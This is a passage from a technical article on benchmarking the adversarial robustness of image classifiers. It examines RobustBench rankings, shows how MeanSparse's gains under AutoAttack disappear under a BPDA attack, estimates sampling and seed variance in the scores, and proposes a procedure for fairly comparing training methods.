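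A few pairs of entries are similar enough to suggest how the choice of training data affects accuracy. Gowal and colleagues' two models use the same network, and the one trained with extra photographs has 6.0 points more robust accuracy and 3.8 points more clean accuracy. For Rebuffi and colleagues' largest network, extra photographs gave 1.9 points more robust accuracy than generated images.

Larger networks help too. With generated images, Rebuffi and colleagues gained 2.9 points by moving from the ResNet-18 variant to WRN-28-10, and another 1.6 by moving to WRN-70-16. Sehwag and colleagues gained 2.8 points by replacing ResNet-18 with WRN-34-10.

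Comparing the models in 11th and 12th place comes closest to testing the training method. Both use the ResNet-18 variant and generated images, but Rade and colleagues also train on "helper" examples. Their model leads by 0.3 points, or 29 test images. The two models may still differ in data augmentation and training length.

On this evidence, training images and network size account for more of the progress than new losses do, though few pairs of models on the list differ only in their loss. Other gaps reflect several changes at once. For example, Wang and colleagues beat Rebuffi and colleagues' generated-image model by 4.6 points with the same network, but they also used a better image generator, many more images and longer training.

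The ranking can mislead when read as a comparison of single ingredients. Rade and colleagues' ResNet-18 variant, trained with generated images, scores 76.15%, while Gowal and colleagues' much larger WRN-70-16, trained without extra images, scores 74.50%. This doesn't show that the smaller network is the more robust design, because the generated images could easily explain the difference.

The RobustBench leaderboard has a column for extra data, but filtering by it doesn't equalize the amount of training data. Its L-infinity table lists models trained on 50 million or even 300 million generated images as using no extra data, the same label it gives a model trained on 50,000 images. The rationale is that a generator may have learned only from CIFAR-10, as Wang and colleagues' did.

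The example submission file that Croce and colleagues provide lacks some of the information needed to compare methods. It has fields for the network, the test radius and whether the developers used additional data, but none for the number of epochs, the batch size, the training radius or the number of training runs.

### MeanSparse under a different attack

MeanSparse adds an operator to the activation functions of an adversarially trained model. If a feature is within a set threshold of its average value, the operator replaces it with the average; otherwise the feature is unchanged. Suppose a feature averages 0.40 and the threshold is 0.10. Values of 0.42 and 0.47 both become 0.40, so if a perturbation moves the feature from 0.42 to 0.47, that change does not reach the rest of the network.

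Within the threshold, the operator's output is constant, so its gradient is zero and gives a PGD attacker no guidance. The attacker can get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real model forwards but replaces the operator with a smoother one when calculating the gradient.

Bunzel lists MeanSparse as the most robust L2 model, with an AutoAttack score of 87.28%. The table by Croce and colleagues ranks it second, with 84.33%. For L-infinity, RobustBench gives both an AutoAttack score and a lower score, which it attributes to a version of AutoAttack's PGD with BPDA.

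| Test | Original model | MeanSparse, AutoAttack | MeanSparse, lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255, WRN-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255, WRN-70-16 variant | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255, WRN-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5, WRN-70-16 | 84.97% | 87.28% | 84.33% |

Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse improves every model by 1.0 to 2.3 points. Under a stronger attack, every modified model scores 0.4 to 2.1 points below its original version. The apparent gain seems to come from making AutoAttack less effective.

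BPDA is probably the reason for the lower L2 score in the last row, because the other three rows follow the same pattern. The original model in that row is probably the one by Wang and colleagues, because it has the same network and almost the same clean accuracy.

AutoAttack automatically warns when a result may be unreliable. In the L-infinity table, it flags neither MeanSparse model, but it does flag a k-winners-take-all model, whose accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40% under further attacks, and a network based on differential equations, whose accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20%.

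### A newer result outside the leaderboard

The randomised oscillator network by Habibi and colleagues reached 82.11% accuracy under 100-step PGD at an L2 budget of 0.5 in 2026, which would rank it fifth. But when they made the adversarial examples on a separate ResNet-50, the network's accuracy was 78.52%, which would rank it ninth.

An attack that uses the model's own gradients should normally do better than one that uses another model's. The model scored lower on the transferred examples than under PGD, so PGD missed perturbations that work. Habibi and colleagues report no AutoAttack result in L2, and RobustBench doesn't accept randomised models, so neither figure belongs in the ranking.

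### What robustness costs in clean accuracy

Papers on adversarial training usually report clean accuracy but not what an ordinary model would achieve. Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of 186 RobustBench models, including the 20 L2 models, with that of several ordinary models. The gaps in the table are in percentage points.

| Ordinary model used for comparison | Its clean accuracy | Average gap for L2 models | Range |
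|---|---|---|---|
| Best published model | 99.50% | −7.71 | −11.48 to −3.76 |
| Median published model | 98.90% | −7.11 | −10.88 to −3.16 |
| Same or similar network | 95.34% (median) | −3.50 | −7.98 to +0.40 |
| Same network only, 9 models | 95.11% (median) | −4.04 | −6.95 to −0.84 |

More than half of the gap to the best published model disappears when the networks are similar, so adversarial training explains only part of the gap. The highest clean accuracy among the 20 L2 models in the paper's tables is 95.74%, which contradicts a caption suggesting that some of them match an ordinary accuracy of 99.44%.

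The positive end of the third range, +0.40, comes from Rebuffi and colleagues' WRN-70-16, trained with extra photographs. Bunzel had no published accuracy for an ordinary WRN-70-16, so he compared it with a smaller network, a WRN-40-8. An ordinary WRN-70-16 trained on the same extra photographs might well have scored higher, so the figure does not show that robustness came without a loss of accuracy.

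Even with the same network, the choice of ordinary model can determine whether a robust model appears to lose or gain clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues' WRN-28-10 has a clean accuracy of 95.16%, which is 0.84 points below the 96.0% that Bunzel uses for this network but 0.38 points above the ordinary WRN-28-10 on RobustBench.

On average, L-infinity models at 8/255 lose more clean accuracy than L2 models. They score 12.01 points below the best published model and 7.59 below a similar network. The L2 and L-infinity lists contain different models, which could explain some of the difference. MadryLab's ResNet-50 models allow a more direct comparison and show the same pattern. The ordinary version has a clean accuracy of 95.25%, the L2 version loses 4.4 points, and the L-infinity version loses 8.2.

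### For and against one fixed test

The main argument for always testing at 0.5 is that it stops researchers from choosing the radius after seeing the results. MadryLab's models trained at 0.5 and 1.0 each beat the other when tested at the radius they were trained on, so a researcher who could choose the test radius could make either model win.

A shared attack is just as valuable. Rice and colleagues reported 58% robust accuracy for an L-infinity model that scored 53.42% under AutoAttack. If every developer used their own attack, a difference of that size could decide the ranking between equally robust models. The ranking's organisers also rerun the standard evaluation themselves.

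Croce and colleagues designed RobustBench partly in response to problems with earlier benchmarks. DEEPSEC averaged a model's accuracy over several attacks instead of counting the worst case, tested models outside their training threat model, and used excessively large perturbations. RobustML collected developers' claims and outsiders' attempts to refute them, but it ran no attacks of its own and too few outsiders took part.

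RobustBench excludes models whose gradients are generally zero, models with random components, and models that solve an optimisation problem for each prediction, because standard attacks are unreliable on them. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that these exclusions can bias the leaderboard, and plan to relax the rules if reliable tests become available.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* argues for reporting whole curves over a range of radii, and its researchers built their own testing platform because existing ones did not provide such curves. Croce and colleagues point out that the study covered only two L2 defences on CIFAR-10, left out some of the strongest defences and attacks, and in a few cases found more robustness than the original papers had claimed. Their criticism of the attacks is fair, but it does not justify testing at only one radius.

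Lorenz and colleagues (2021) raise a different objection in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* They argue that AutoAttack's perturbations at L-infinity 8/255 are unrealistically strong, because simple detection algorithms and human observers can spot them almost every time. Other attacks succeed about as often and are much harder to detect. They also argue that results on small images such as CIFAR-10's do not carry over to larger ones, where gradient-based attacks are even easier to detect.

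This is a good reason not to treat a leaderboard score as a measure of security in practice. It applies less to the L2 test, where a change spread evenly over the image is much fainter. A detectable attack can still reveal a real weakness in the classifier, which matters when comparing two training methods. The objection about image size also applies to L2, at least until someone repeats the comparison on larger images.

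Researchers can report both the score at 0.5, for comparison with other work, and the curve, provided they choose the radii in advance and use an attack that is strong at all of them.

### How much of a gap could be chance?

The CIFAR-10 test set is a sample of the images a classifier might face, and another 10,000 photographs would give a slightly different score. If the model's robust accuracy over all such images is p, the standard error of the score on N images is

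$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

At 70% accuracy, the standard error is 0.46 percentage points on 10,000 images and 1.45 points on 1,000. About 95% of samples give a score within two standard errors of the true accuracy, so a score of 70% on 1,000 images is compatible with a true accuracy from about 67% to 73%.

If a researcher tests two models on separate samples of the same size and each has an accuracy near 70%, the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of either score alone. This is 0.65 percentage points for samples of 10,000 images and 2.05 for samples of 1,000.

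By that formula, 12 of the 19 gaps between adjacent models in the L2 ranking are smaller than two standard errors. The scores of the models in 7th and 8th place differ by one image.

The formula is too pessimistic here, though, because RobustBench tests every model on the same images. Some images are easy for both models and some are too hard for both, and neither kind affects the difference. Only the images on which the models disagree matter. Let b be the number that only model A classifies correctly under attack, and c the number that only model B does. The standard error of the difference is then about

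$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{N}}$$

Suppose A scores 70% and B scores 71% on 10,000 images, where only A is correct on b = 300 images and only B is correct on c = 400. The paired standard error is 0.26 points, so B's one-point lead is almost four standard errors. Treating the scores as independent would give a standard error of 0.64 points and leave the result in doubt. With 1,000 images and the same proportions, even the paired standard error is 0.84 points, and the lead could easily be due to chance.

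Pairing helps most when the models fail on similar sets of images. If their errors were unrelated, b would be 2,030 and c would be 2,130, and the paired formula would also give 0.64. The published totals don't include these counts, but anyone can download the models from RobustBench and compute b and c.

The standard error does not account for a weak attack. MeanSparse's L2 score fell by 2.95 points between the two evaluations, about eight times the standard error for a score near 85%. More test images would have reduced the standard error but would not have corrected the initial overestimate.

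### Variation between training runs

A paired test can show that one trained model is better than another, but not that one training method is better, because a second run of the same method produces a different model. The starting weights, the order of the batches and the random changes to the training images all vary with the seed, the number that initialises the random number generator.

Variation between training runs depends on the method. Habibi and colleagues trained their network five times and report an accuracy of 76.63% ± 0.76 at L-infinity 8/255. In Croce and Hein's experiments, the standard deviation was only 0.1 points over three runs of L2 training with a ResNet-18.

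If the standard deviation between runs is 0.76 points, the difference between two single runs of the same method has a standard deviation of 1.07 points. A researcher who trained one model with each of two equally good methods would therefore often see a gap of a point. With five runs of each method, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to 0.48 points. If the standard deviation between runs were 0.1 points, the figure for two single runs would be only about 0.14 points.

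A comparison of methods needs enough test images to limit sampling error and enough training runs to average out the variation between runs. Increasing one doesn't reduce the error that comes from having too few of the other.

Reporting only the best run also biases the comparison. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.76 points, the best of five runs is on average about 0.9 points above the method's true mean. That is enough to move a model several places in parts of the L2 ranking.

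### A procedure for comparing two methods

Suppose a researcher has a new loss function and wants to know whether it beats ordinary PGD training at L2 0.5.

1. **Fix the norm, radius and pixel scale.** Both methods use the L2 norm, a test radius of exactly 0.5 and pixel values from 0 to 1, with any normalisation inside the model.
2. **Fix the network and the data.** This includes generated images and augmentation. If the new loss needs extra images, the PGD baseline gets them too.
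3. **Choose a rule for training length.** The researcher decides before training whether to match updates, computation or each method's own best point. Both methods also get the same number of attempts at tuning the learning rate and, if the comparison allows it, the training radius.
4. **Select checkpoints on validation images.** Both methods use the same held-out training images and the same multi-step attack. The test images play no part in any choice.
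5. **Train with several seeds.** Five runs per method is a reasonable start. The paper gives the average and the standard deviation, and includes any runs that failed.
6. **Test with a strong attack.** The researcher runs AutoAttack on all 10,000 test images and saves the result for each one, so that a paired comparison is possible. Any component that might interfere with gradients also needs an attack designed for it.
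7. **Report clean accuracy and the curve.** The radii could be 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, for example, as long as the researcher picks them before seeing the results.

Training takes more compute than evaluation. A 200-epoch PGD run takes about 110 million image gradients. A full AutoAttack evaluation of a model with 70% robust accuracy takes roughly 14 million gradients, plus about 35 million forward passes for Square Attack. If a forward pass takes a third as much compute as a gradient, the evaluation takes less than a quarter as much as the training run. A researcher may have enough compute for ten training runs with a ResNet-18 but not with a WRN-70-16 and 50 million generated images. They can then do the full comparison on the smaller network and train the large one once per method, but the single large runs are much weaker evidence about which loss is better.
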